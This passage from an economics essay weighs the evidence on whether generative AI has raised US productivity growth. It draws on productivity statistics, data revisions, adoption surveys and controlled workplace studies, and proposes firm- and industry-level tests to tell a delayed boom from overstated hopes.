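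Crafts concludes that the paradox "stems largely from unrealistic expectations". New equipment is at first a tiny part of an economy, so even spectacular improvements in it add little to the total. His comparison depends on the starting date, however. Businesses had been using computers since the 1950s, and counting from then would make computing look slower.

The estimates also explain how Solow could miss a contribution of this size. Computing was adding to growth while other sources of growth were weakening, so the total did not rise. AI's contribution could be hidden in the same way. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, will raise productivity growth only if it more than offsets the shrinking contribution of earlier information technology. If the older technology's contribution fell by half a percentage point and AI added half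 a point, growth would stay the same and AI would appear to have had no effect.

### Growth since 2022

US productivity, measured as output per hour, grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to the think tank EIG. The difference of 0.7 points matches Aghion and Bunel's estimate of what AI might add, but the faster growth began several months before the release of ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small.

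Federal Reserve staff mostly doubt that AI caused the pickup in productivity growth. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far and that the pickup probably reflects earlier developments. They do expect large and lasting effects in time. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but this explains little of the national change.

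US output per hour grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the trend since 2022 and below the average of the computer boom. Growth in the third quarter itself was faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The official estimate a month earlier had been 3.6%, and the rate for the second quarter was 2.1%.

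Revisions can change even averages over several years. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That revision is almost three times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's yearly effect.

Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. He reports that it grew by just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, and contrasts this with a headline rate of 1.8% for the final quarter. He calls both figures labour productivity, but the San Francisco series he links to measures total factor productivity, which also subtracts the contribution of extra capital, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The 0.2% still suggests that efficiency hardly improved that year.

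The AI boom also raises GDP before AI makes anybody more productive, because building a data centre counts as output. Soto and colleagues find that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports of computer equipment offset much of that contribution. Strong GDP growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI is useful to the companies that buy it.

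Many companies have barely started using AI. About 18% of US firms had adopted it by the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, summarized in the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the share was 69%. Part of the gap is probably because the surveys cover different firms, since large firms use AI more than small ones. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow.

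### From a faster task to a national total

Controlled studies of AI at work often find much larger gains than appear in national figures. In the customer service study that Frey cites, the average gain was 14%, but novices gained far more and the most experienced workers gained little. This fits the idea that the AI assistant passed on what good workers already knew. The programmers who were slowed down by AI tools lost time largely to writing prompts, waiting for results and correcting them.

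Even good studies of particular tasks can be a poor guide to ordinary workplaces. *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, a review on Alex Imas's blog, points out that researchers often train participants and tell them to use the tool, while many employees get neither the training nor the instruction.

The gains are also smaller for the whole economy than for a single task. Suppose AI cuts the time analysts spend writing reports by 40%, and reports take up 30% of their week. That saves 12% of their time. If they use half of the saved time for other productive work, their output rises by about 6%. If analysts account for a fifth of the work in a company, its output rises by about 1.2%, and if half of all companies get the same benefit, national output rises by 0.6%. Spread over three years, this is 0.2 points a year, no larger than the March revision.

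Some published estimates of AI's productivity gains assume that workers put all the time they save to productive use, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The gain is smaller if they don't, and bottlenecks elsewhere in a company can reduce it further.

This chain can also miss gains. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues said AI helped mainly through innovation and higher demand, not lower costs. A company that uses AI to develop a product it could not otherwise have made may gain a great deal without saving any working time. However, the executives perceived larger gains than their companies' figures showed.

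### What later figures could settle

The figures so far are consistent with a delayed boom, lasting weak links, or hopes that were too high. They rule out the claim that AI has already added several percentage points to US growth. Telling the three explanations apart would require looking at particular industries and firms as well as the national total.

Soto and colleagues group industries by how much AI could affect their work. Information, finance and professional services are the most exposed, while construction, transport and hospitality are among the least. Productivity appears to have grown faster in the most exposed group, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady. A widening gap between the groups would be early evidence that AI is having an effect, although the industries could also diverge for other reasons.

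That gap alone would not show whether a national boom was coming, because the Baumol effect also starts with fast growth in the exposed industries. Later changes in spending and total growth would be more informative.

| Explanation | Output per hour in exposed industries | Their share of spending | Output per hour in the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed boom | Speeds up as firms reorganize | Falls slowly, if at all | Speeds up and keeps growing fast |
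| Weak links in other industries | Speeds up | Falls steadily as their prices drop | Speeds up a little, then slows |
| Weak links inside firms, or false hopes | Barely speeds up, even after firms reorganize | Changes little | Changes little |

Because few firms have reorganized around AI, a delayed boom would currently look much like the case in the last row. The best early test is to compare firms that have reorganized with similar firms that haven't. With computers, the benefits to a firm peaked about seven years after it invested. If AI follows that timetable, firms that began reorganizing in 2026 should be clearly ahead of similar competitors by about 2033. If they aren't, delay becomes a much weaker explanation. Researchers would also need to check how these firms performed before they reorganized, since well-managed firms may be both more productive and quicker to adopt AI.

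A lag in the productivity figures is easier to reconcile with the claim that AI's effect will be large than with the claim that it will come quickly. According to St. Louis Fed comments reported by Fortune (2026), new technologies have typically taken 20 to 30 years to spread, and shortening the lag to three to five years for AI "would be a huge change". Weak figures until well into the 2030s would be consistent with AI matching steam's effect over several decades, but not with growth of 15% by 2030, because even a seven-year lag would be too long for that.
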